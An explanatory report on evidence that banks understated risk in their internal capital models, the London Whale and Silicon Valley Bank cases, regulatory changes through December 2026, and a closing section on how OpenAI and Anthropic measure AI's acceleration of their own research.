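Behn and colleagues think interest rates show that banks understated their risk. Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, even when lending to the same firm in the same year. Basel II's use test allowed such a gap between pricing and regulatory estimates if the bank could justify it.

This evidence is only suggestive. The Bundesbank does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and firms' accounts, which they could do for fewer than 12,000 of the yearly observations. They also acknowledged in a 2015 draft that a bank can charge more because its customers have few alternatives.

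The pattern of errors is harder to explain as honest mistakes. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) than better-capitalised banks did for the same firm in the same year. The understatement disappeared in the quarter of loans made by the best-capitalised banks. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower PDs.

Estimated probabilities of default on existing loans barely changed when a portfolio moved to the IRB approach. Supervisors would have noticed if banks had simply cut their estimates once a model was approved. But in 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suspect that staff left out unfavourable information that nobody else could check, such as doubts about a firm's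 management. The model's formula would then stay the same while its inputs became more favourable.

Honest errors probably explain some of the German result, through what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose three banks honestly put a firm's PD at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so only its estimate enters the records. Across many loans, the recorded PDs will be too low even though every bank did its best. But a bank that won loans through optimism should have charged lower interest on them, and the German banks charged more.

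Supervisors had little chance of seeing any of this. They checked hundreds of models one at a time, so they had few defaults by which to judge each model, and they did not see the interest rates on individual loans. Behn and colleagues, by contrast, could pool the loans of 45 banks over five years.

### American loans with several lenders

Large American companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share a single loan. Since 2009 the biggest lenders have had to send supervisors their own risk estimates for these loans every quarter. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used the reports of fifteen banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013 to measure how far each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

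Some banks consistently reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) than the median and others consistently reported higher ones, with bank averages ranging from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. A core capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower, when the typical loan had a PD of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the gap in average PD between low-capital and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point. For a loan with average terms, cutting the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from 90% to 75%.

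Plosser and Santos worked through several innocent explanations:

- A poorly skilled bank should make errors in both directions, and these banks' errors leaned one way.
- A bank with little capital may simply be relaxed about risk. But the link held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so a bank's estimates fell relative to its peers' when its own capital ratio fell.
- A bank may join only the loans it feels optimistic about. But the link was even stronger for new loans that the bank had arranged itself, where it could hardly stay out.

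The understatement was also greater on large loans, which affect a bank's capital more, and on loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates of the probability of default (PDs) explained less of the interest rate on the loans than other banks' PDs did, so they seem to have been less informative as well as lower.

However, the American banks in the sample were still in their trial period, so a low PD did not yet reduce their required capital. They may have been settling on methods that would reduce it later. Plosser and Santos also measured how far each bank was from the capital ratio they would expect for a bank of its type, and on that measure the link was statistically significant only for the foreign banks. Some of those banks already had approval to use their models, so this is what one would expect if the motive was to reduce required capital.

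In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their estimates of the probability of default differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like noise, though a minority of banks may have deliberately understated their risk.

### Risk weights after approval

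In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2013), Mariathasan and Merrouche followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. They compared each bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets before and after its supervisor approved its use of the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. After approval, the ratio fell by about 2.9 percentage points from an average of 51.5%. For the average bank, that raised the reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

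A fall of this kind could be exactly what Basel II intended, so Mariathasan and Merrouche set out what else should be true under each explanation:

| Why risk weights might fall | What should also happen | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Banks moved into safer loans | The fall disappears after allowing for the mix of loans | Unclear, because few banks published the mix |
| The old weights were too high | Lower risk weights do not hide a fragile bank | Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose beforehand at those outside the IRB approach and fell at weakly capitalised ones inside it |
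| The models were honestly wrong | Banks with the biggest falls make more bad loans | Bad loans did not rise at weakly capitalised banks |
| Banks chose flattering models | The fall is larger where capital is short and supervision is thin | Both were true |

The last row is the strongest part of the study. The fall was smaller in countries with strict outside audits and larger where a supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee. A purely technical error would not vary with how closely banks were monitored.

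The rest of the study is more doubtful. A weak bank may have few bad loans on its books because it is slow to admit that loans have gone bad, as Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledged. Annual accounts also cannot show whether two banks rate the same borrower differently, so the study complements the German and American ones but cannot replace them.

### Trading losses when capital is low

Value-at-risk (VaR) figures are easier to test, because a bank learns within a day whether it had an exception, meaning a loss larger than the estimate. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have exceptions on only 1% of days, or 0.63 times a quarter. So if banks have more exceptions when they are short of capital, greater risk-taking alone does not explain the increase.

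Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 by large American, European and Canadian banks. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the number expected from accurate models, but the average was 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

After allowing for differences between banks and for conditions in each quarter, Begley and colleagues found that a fall in equity of one standard deviation led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses. It was also stronger after a fall in the bank's share price and when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reported VaR was least reliable when supervisors most needed it.

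Begley and colleagues still found a link between lost capital and failing models after allowing for banks' exposure to mortgage securities. That exposure could have explained the link, because a bank with a large mortgage portfolio in 2007 would have lost capital and then had losses exceed its slow-moving VaR even if it was not deliberately understating its risk. They also found that a bank's VaR responded less to recent market volatility when the bank had less equity, which suggests that choices about the model's settings played a part.

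Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of a threshold in the Basel backtesting rules. A bank with five exceptions in a year leaves the green zone and needs more capital. This is the largest single penalty in the rules, so a bank with four exceptions has more to lose from another than a bank that already has five. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. They attribute this to the weaker incentive to be careful, since a model's quality should not change abruptly between four exceptions and five.

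That is clever but not decisive. The multiplier keeps rising within the yellow zone, so a bank there still has a reason to avoid more exceptions. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank that has just had its fifth may be in the middle of a run of them.

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data by hand on the methods that banks used to calculate value at risk, including the type of simulation and the length of the price history. Reported risk differed systematically with the method, though all of the methods could be within the rules. Banks with little equity tended to pick the less conservative ones.

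### The London Whale

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used JPMorgan Chase's internal records to show what happened inside the bank, which a statistical pattern cannot do. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Other traders had nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who traded the derivatives in London, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

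By January 2012 the positions were losing money and the office had breached its VaR limit. At the end of the month the bank gave it a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million almost overnight. This ended the breach, although the traders had not cut their positions. According to Demos, an advocacy group, banks normally run a new model beside the old one for several months to look for anomalies, and JPMorgan did not do so. After the change, the traders added to their bets.

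JPMorgan withdrew the model in May, after the losses had become public. Four months later it revised the model again, which cut the whole bank's VaR by 20%, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate findings.

Staff in the office had argued that the old model overstated their risk, and they may have believed it. Banks' VaRs were often too high in calm periods. But a bank that questions its models only when they show more risk than it would like will correct the errors that overstate risk and leave those that understate it. Its estimates will drift downwards even if staff make every correction in good faith.

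When the subcommittee published its report in March 2013, its chairman, Carl Levin, said the traders had ignored their risk limits, concealed losses and "misinformed the public", the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported. The subcommittee also criticised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's federal supervisor, for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly. JPMorgan had told the agency in January 2012 about the breach and about the new model that would reduce the VaR, but the agency did not pursue either. The new model halved the VaR although the portfolio had not shrunk, and the agency could have asked why without understanding the model.

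### How much of the disagreement was legitimate?

Banks hold different assets, so their average risk weights should differ. In 2013 the Basel Committee published two exercises that gave banks identical hypothetical portfolios, to try to separate the effect of their assets from the effect of their models.

The Basel Committee asked large international banks how much capital their models would require for the same trading portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the gap arose because some supervisors imposed higher multipliers or stricter rules than others. Much of the rest came from modelling choices that the rules allowed, such as how many years of prices to use. Britain's Financial Services Authority had found a similarly wide range when it gave banks a common portfolio of loans.

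The exercise on loans was more reassuring. The Committee asked 32 banking groups to rate the same governments, banks and large companies, and found that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what banks held. Banks broadly agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed about how risky the borrowers were overall. If every bank had used the median estimates, a bank reporting a capital ratio of 10% might have had one anywhere between 8% and 12%, although the ratios of 22 of the 32 would have moved by less than one percentage point.

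Much of the remaining disagreement between banks could be honest. A bank with 1,000 borrowers whose true probability of default is 0.05% a year will see about one default every two years, so two careful banks can reach estimates that differ by half. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found in *Banking on Disagreement* that lenders in American loan syndicates disagreed partly because their credit models and private information differed, as well as their incentives. Loans on which they disagreed more carried higher interest rates, so investors seem to have treated the disagreement as real uncertainty about the borrower.

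However, comparing each bank with the median cannot detect an error that most banks share. In the safest-looking group of German loans, defaults were about nine times the average estimate, but a bank whose estimates for that group were near the median would have looked normal. Some of the reassurance in the Basel Committee's loan exercise therefore depends on the typical bank's estimates being accurate.

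### Did the models improve lending?

Approved models did some of what Basel II promised. Behn and colleagues found that German models that had been approved were better than those still awaiting approval at separating borrowers who would default from those who would not. A model can do this well and still be wrong about the level of risk. If three firms have true default probabilities of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and a model estimates 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%, it ranks them perfectly but halves every figure. Those estimates would help a loan officer choose which firm to lend to, but a supervisor who used them to set capital would set it too low.

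German banks that adopted the IRB approach also increased their corporate lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. They favoured firms with low PDs, as the Basel Committee had hoped, but those were the firms whose risk they understated most. The new loans were at least as risky as loans outside the approach but carried less capital. Because only the largest banks used the models, the extra lending moved business to them from small banks.

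In a summary for the Cato Institute, Haselmann and Vig went further and wrote that the reform had increased banks' total credit risk. But by 2021, Behn and colleagues left open whether the additional lending was worth having less capital behind it. The German data cannot settle that, because the harm from low capital appears only when a bank comes close to failing.

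## 2009 to 2026: how regulators limited their reliance on banks' models

Regulators started changing the rules in 2009, before economists had published most of this evidence. They let banks keep using their models but added other limits, some of which don't depend on models.

### A leverage ratio for everyone

In 2010 the Basel Committee responded to the crisis with Basel III, a new accord that included a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. American regulators had insisted on a leverage ratio in 2005, but most other countries had never had one. The ratio divides core capital by total assets plus many off-balance-sheet promises, such as the credit lines that banks had given their own vehicles before 2007. It does not use banks' risk estimates, so a bank cannot improve it by revising them.

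A 3% minimum is low, since it permits leverage of 33 to 1, roughly Bear Stearns's leverage when it failed. American regulators set higher minimums for the eight largest banking groups, at 5% for each group and 6% for its insured banks.

The old objection that a leverage ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets returned immediately. Suppose a dealer earns 10 cents a year on $100 of US Treasury bonds. At a 5% leverage ratio, the bonds tie up $5 of capital and return 2% on it, so a bank at its limit has reason to hold assets that earn more. In November 2025 the American agencies cut the requirement to between about 3.5% and 4.25% for the groups and at most 4% for their banks. *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* gives 1 April 2026 as the effective date. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reports that six months after that date Michelle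 Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasuries.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who held Bowman's job until early 2025, voted against the cut. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), he said the rule lowered capital requirements at the largest groups' banks by $219 billion and objected that it weakened the ratio as a backstop. The requirement for the groups as a whole fell far less, so they can move most of that capital within the group but cannot pay it out to shareholders. Barr's point about the backstop still holds, because a leverage ratio matters most when risk weights fall, and American regulators proposed lowering risk weights four months later.

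### The output floor

The Basel Committee took until December 2017 to agree on a limit to how much internal models could reduce banks' capital requirements. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standardised weights that apply to banks without models. The total it uses cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standardised figure.

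The mortgages in the Basel II example have a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 20%. The bank's model gives them a risk weight of 15.6%, while the revised standardised weight is 30% if each loan is between 60% and 80% of the house's value. One bank holds only $100 billion of these mortgages. Another holds the same amount of them plus $100 billion of company loans, which its models weight at 90% and the standardised rules at 100%.

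| | Mortgage lender | Mixed bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets, own models | $15.6 billion | $105.6 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets, standardised | $30 billion | $130 billion |
| Floor (72.5% of standardised) | $21.8 billion | $94.3 billion |
| Figure that counts | $21.8 billion | $105.6 billion |
| Capital at 8% | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Capital under a 3% leverage ratio | $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion |

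The floor raises the mortgage lender's requirement by about 40% but does not change the mixed bank's, although both hold the same mortgages and use the same model. This is because the Committee applied the floor to a bank's total and not to each portfolio. A large bank can therefore keep using a very optimistic mortgage model as long as its other models produce risk weights close to the standardised ones. The leverage ratio is stricter than the floor for the mortgage lender, so the floor mainly constrains banks between these two types.

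Once the floor binds, banks again have the incentive they had under the 1988 rules to favor risky loans. Another $100 lent to an unrated company adds $5.80 to required capital (72.5% of $8), however risky the borrower is. In the earlier example, the safe loan returns 10% on required capital and the risky one 28%, compared with 25% and 13% under the Basel II formula. Defenders of the floor reasonably answer that it binds only when a bank's models are far below the official weights, and that those models are the most likely to be wrong. But some banks do have unusually safe customers, and the floor makes them hold extra capital because other banks' models are too optimistic.

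The Committee also set minimums for the inputs, such as a probability of default of at least 0.05%, and stopped banks from estimating their own loss given default for loans to large companies. These companies default so rarely that few banks have enough losses to base an estimate on.

### Supervisors make their own estimates

A floor limits the effect of a bank's own risk estimate but does not give supervisors a better one. In early 2009 American supervisors made their own estimate, projecting that the 19 largest bank groups would lose about $600 billion over two years in a recession worse than the one then expected. They published the results for each bank and told ten of the groups to raise a combined $75 billion in new capital. The Treasury was prepared to provide whatever investors would not.

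Barr, who was at the Treasury then, calls the test an ad hoc measure to reverse a loss of confidence in banks in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). It worked, partly because government money backed it. The European version lacked both that money and the independence, since banks ran the calculations themselves under common instructions. The 2011 test also applied no market losses to government bonds that banks meant to keep. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed in July with one of the better scores and needed a rescue in October.

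Congress made the American test a yearly requirement, and the Federal Reserve ran its own models on detailed data from the banks. Since 2020 the result has directly affected each bank's capital requirement through a "stress capital buffer". The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula, which is the largest fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test's hypothetical recession plus a year of dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls by 2.8 percentage points in the test and its dividends are worth 0.6 points, its buffer is 3.4%. The bank must hold that on top of a 4.5% minimum, and the eight largest groups must add a surcharge for their size and importance.

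This reversed the 1996 arrangement, since a bank could no longer lower its requirement by choosing a more lenient model. It also replaced many models with one, so if the official model misses a risk, no bank's requirement will account for it.

Interest rates are the best current example. The Levy note points out that the test counts the extra income banks earn when rates are high but misses much of the fall in value of the bonds they already own. The test's scenario also assumes that rates fall in a recession, so it does not cover a recession in which inflation keeps them high. The average projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, which the note attributes to higher projected revenue, since projected losses did not fall.

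### Publishing the test

Banks, by contrast, complained that the Federal Reserve set a binding requirement with models they could not see, and that the result fluctuated from year to year. Their trade associations sued in December 2024, according to Banking Dive. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment every year and to average each bank's last two results. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reports that the plan required public comment on any model change that moved one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average bank's by 0.1.

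In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr set out ten objections. Several of them amount to the history of risk weights over again:

- Banks will move into assets whose risk the published models understate.
- They will buy hedges that look good in the test and that they could not keep up in a real crisis.
- They will object to every feature that raises requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them, so the models will drift one way.
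- They will neglect their own risk management and copy the official model, producing a "model monoculture".

Barr also calculated that three of the new models, for credit, trading and operational losses, would have improved the 2024 or 2025 results by about one percentage point of capital, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected a fourth model, for revenue, to largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would use the banks' own estimates of some income and costs. If he is right, banks' figures will again influence a test that supervisors designed to avoid relying on them.

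The banks' case has some merit, because secret models can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing, and a requirement that swings with modelling changes gives a bank little information about its risk. Disclosure would do little harm if the stress test were only diagnostic. But the test sets capital, and a published formula that sets capital is in effect a risk weight, which banks can arbitrage in the same way. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese article on the final vote, that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, wanted supervisors to stop setting capital with the test and use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

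The Board adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It expects them to halve the year-to-year variation in requirements without materially changing their level. Each year, the largest trading banks will be tested against two hypothetical market shocks, and the worse result will count. From 2028, buffers will be based on the average of two years' results. If a bank's capital ratio is projected to fall by 1.6 percentage points one year and 4.0 the next, its buffer will reflect a fall of 2.8 rather than 4.0. The requirement will therefore lag when risk is rising, as it did under the sixty-day average in the 1996 rules.

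Meanwhile, the stress tests have had less effect. The Federal Reserve (2026) voted in February to leave banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027 while it considered comments. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), saying the buffers were outdated. In June all 32 banks passed a test of what Daly (2026), in *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*, describes as a hypothetical $708 billion property disaster. They then paid shareholders record sums.

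### Harder tests for trading models

The Committee's quickest fix, in July 2009, addressed the low capital requirements that resulted when banks calculated VaR from calm periods. Banks had to calculate a second, "stressed" VaR using prices from a year of severe stress, such as 2008, so that this part of the requirement would not shrink after years of calm markets. They multiplied each VaR by at least three and added the results. The share-and-bond portfolio from the 1996 example needed about $16 million of capital. If its stressed VaR were twice its ordinary one, it would need another $32 million, for a total of about $48 million.

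A larger rewrite of the rules followed in 2016, with revisions in 2019. It replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For the share-and-bond portfolio, the average loss over the worst two and a half of the 100 days is $1.9 million, close to the VaR of $1.7 million. If shares fall 40% on the worst day instead of 4%, expected shortfall rises to $10.5 million, while VaR stays the same. The trader's contract that loses $50 million on one day in 200 has a VaR of zero but an expected shortfall of roughly $10 million.

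Supervisors also began to approve models desk by desk. Before, one approval could cover a bank's whole trading business, and a bad model on a small desk disappeared in the total. Under the new rules, each desk has to pass two tests:

- Backtesting, with no more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level.
- A comparison of the daily profits that the risk model explains with those that the traders' own pricing models produce.

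A trading desk that fails must use the standardised rules. The comparison of profits would have been difficult for Bear Stearns, whose risk managers and traders used different models for the same mortgages. Two further rules address the losses of 2007. Banks may not use models for securitised debt, including the super senior CDOs whose risk UBS's model put near zero, and they must hold extra capital for any risk whose price they can rarely observe in real trades.

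A weakness of the rewritten rules is that they set capital with expected shortfall but still backtest desks' models with VaR. Nobody has found a simple way to backtest expected shortfall, because it is an average of losses that rarely happen.

### Checking the models one by one

The most thorough check of banks' loan models came from the European Central Bank (ECB), which became supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. It could compare banks across countries and was independent of the national agencies that had approved their models. De Larosière had objected that a single office would be too far from most banks, but in this work the distance helped. Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 shortcomings.

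The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total calculated with the reviewed models. At an 8% capital requirement, that means €22 billion more capital. The banks' core capital ratios fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average.

This is the best measurement of what a supervisor gains by examining banks' models closely. If the errors had been random, the corrections should have roughly cancelled out. They did not, which fits the studies of German and American loans. This does not prove that banks deliberately understated their risks, because an examiner looking for weaknesses is more likely to find a missing margin than an excessive one. The review also took about five years and many specialists.

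American regulators tried to make banks do more to check their own models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covered all of a bank's models, not only those that set capital. The regulators expected banks to keep a list of their models, have people who had not built the models validate them, compare predictions with results, and tell their boards about the models' limitations. The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill to find faults, no stake in the outcome and enough influence to get the faults fixed.

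Those conditions are hard to meet inside one company. Nine months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan's own reviewers approved the VaR model that halved the London Whale's reported risk. The bank later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. Guidance is not law, so an examiner can criticise a bank for ignoring it but needs other grounds to penalise it. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told smaller banks that they did not need to validate every model each year.

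### New powers over whole groups

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. In July 2011 the Comptroller of the Currency took over supervision of most of its savings banks, and the Federal Reserve took over supervision of the companies that owned them. This made the Federal Reserve the consolidated supervisor of nearly every American group that included a bank. The Act also loosened the 1999 restrictions that had made group supervisors defer to each subsidiary's regulator.

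Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had chosen to become bank holding companies during the panic of September 2008, and so came under Federal Reserve supervision. Under the old law, they could have left that supervision by giving up their banks. The Dodd-Frank Act kept any large group that had taken government capital under the Federal Reserve, even if it gave up its bank.

A new council of regulators could place a company with little or no banking business, such as AIG, under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its failure would endanger the financial system. The council chose AIG in 2013 and released it in 2017, after it had shrunk by about half. By October 2018 all four companies the council had chosen were free of this supervision, including the insurer MetLife, which had won its case in court. The council still has this power, but it depends on regulators being willing to use it in good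 times against firms that can mount a strong legal challenge.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California served technology start-ups. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited money from investors, and it put much of this into long-term government-backed bonds. Credit models were irrelevant because the bonds would almost certainly pay in full, but the bonds lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it had classed as held to maturity, compared with about $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital.

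The bank looked healthy on both kinds of ratio, with core capital at about 12% of risk-weighted assets and a leverage ratio of about 8%, more than double the Basel minimum. An output floor would not have helped. The bank was not yet subject to the yearly stress test, and it would probably have passed anyway, because the scenarios at the time assumed falling interest rates.

When the bank failed, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had 31 formal criticisms outstanding against it, about three times the usual number for a bank of its kind, including several on how it would find cash in a crisis. They had noted weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in three successive yearly examinations, but made no formal criticism of those weaknesses until November 2022. In spring 2022 the bank's own model had shown it breaching its limit for that risk. The bank changed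 the model's assumption about how long depositors would stay, and the model then showed no breach. That summer the supervisors lowered the bank's management rating and started drafting an enforcement agreement.

They were still drafting it on 8 March 2023, when the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning. The authorities closed the bank on 10 March.

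Supervisors here had the data, enough skill to identify the main problem and, unlike the OTS, clear legal power to act. In a review of its own conduct, the Federal Reserve blamed rules that Congress and the Board had loosened in 2018 and 2019, and supervisors' habit of collecting more evidence and seeking agreement before acting. Beim had described a similar habit at the New York Fed in 2009. A later independent review by the consultancy Starling found that splitting authority between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks had weakened supervision, according to 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of Bowman's testimony to Congress. Bowman has since moved decisions from committees to named officials who are accountable for them.

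That is a sensible remedy for slow decisions, though the officials will have fewer staff. By March 2026 the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. It has also given less weight to management in its ratings of large banks. regreport.info's *Fed's Barr warns of 'real dangers' from weakened bank supervision* (2025) quotes Barr's worry that risk could grow "even in institutions that look good on paper". Silicon Valley Bank was such an institution, and the rating that fell was its management rating.

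### The rules in December 2026

The United States has still not adopted the last part of Basel III. A 2023 proposal would have raised large banks' capital requirements considerably, and the banks opposed it. In March 2026 the agencies withdrew it and proposed a lighter version, which the R Street Institute welcomed in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new proposal gave no starting date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, said this would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

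The largest American banks now calculate their risk-weighted assets both with models and with standard weights, and the higher requirement applies. The proposal would leave them one calculation. For loans it would use official weights, with no PDs or LGDs from the bank, so on credit risk the Americans would trust models less than Basel III does. Trading is another matter. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Barr objected that the proposal drops the output floor for trading risk and makes the standardised figure a cap. Suppose a firm has only trading risk and a standardised requirement of $1.5 billion:

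| Requirement from the firm's model | Under Basel's floor | Under the American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

A cap has some justification, because the Basel penalties for hard-to-price risks can push a good model's figure above the standardised one and lead banks to give up modelling. But it protects banks from overly cautious models without protecting the public from overly optimistic ones, which is the wrong priority given what happened in 2007.

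Barr estimated that the proposals and the stress-test changes would together cut the largest banks' core equity requirements by 4.8%. With the lower leverage ratio included, the eight biggest groups' requirements would fall by 6%, or $60 billion. Barr had led the work on the 2023 proposal, so he was defending his own plan. Bowman responds that the changes match requirements more closely to actual risk and end years of uncertainty.

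One part of the package, which Barr supported, responds directly to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Banks of its size would have to count unrealised losses on bonds they hold for possible sale when calculating their capital. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses, however, were on bonds it had committed to hold to maturity, and banks would still not have to count losses on those bonds.

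| Place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States, capital rules | Proposed in March 2026, final vote expected this month |
| United States, leverage ratio | Lower requirement for the largest groups since 1 April 2026 |
| United States, stress tests | New rules adopted on 30 September 2026, averaging from 2028 |
| European Union | Most of Basel III in force since January 2025. Output floor at 55% this year, rising to 72.5% in 2030. New trading rules due on 1 January 2027 |
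| Britain | Start on 1 January 2027, with banks' own trading models following a year later. Output floor reaches 72.5% in 2030 |

The European Commission has postponed its trading rules twice, by a year each time, so that European banks would not face them before their American rivals did. Britain delayed its rules for much the same reason. Barr fears that a weak American version will start a "race to the bottom" among countries, which the Committee set out to prevent in 1988.

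## 2025 to 2026: AI developers' own measures of how AI speeds up AI research

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the developers themselves, much as banks' risk estimates came from the banks. Outsiders cannot see what a company's unreleased models can do or how its researchers spend their time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, began publishing numbers on how much AI contributes to their research, and Anthropic privately showed an outside evaluator much more than it published.

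### Automation and acceleration

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation means that AI does some of this work. Acceleration is the resulting increase in the pace of progress, which can be much smaller than the share of work automated.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four hours deciding what to try and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 4.4 hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would work only twice as fast unless AI also sped up the other four hours. Any wait for chips to run the experiments reduces the gain further.

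Regulators care about the pace because better models could do better research, which would produce the next models sooner. Researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities might then arrive before the defences against them, and legislatures and other institutions would not speed up to match. Fewer people might also understand the work well enough to catch errors in it, although AI agents leave detailed logs that could make them easier to audit than human staff. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was worried enough in September 2026 to call for mandatory safety rules and hoped for an industry slowdown.

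### Success on real research tasks

The most direct measure is how often AI agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI system classified past sessions by how long the task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. The follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents succeeded with no human help:

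| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

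The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. For example, if researchers delegated only those two kinds of work and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents had not improved at either.

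The measure also covers only the work that researchers chose to delegate. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did in August, so their success rate could be high even if people directed almost all of the research. The September analysis left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which are probably more common in exploratory research than in fixing bugs.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they take people, and some of the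 ratings come from Claude.

OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks and Anthropic's 26% is the share of all work that Claude led, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the companies. Neither figure converts directly into a speedup. If the tasks that Claude led took no human time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's researchers would work 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise those tasks, or higher, because Claude also helps with the tasks that people lead.

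### More code and busier agents

Companies can easily measure how much their staff use AI. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. In October the agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but agent time counts the same whether the idea being tried is good or bad.

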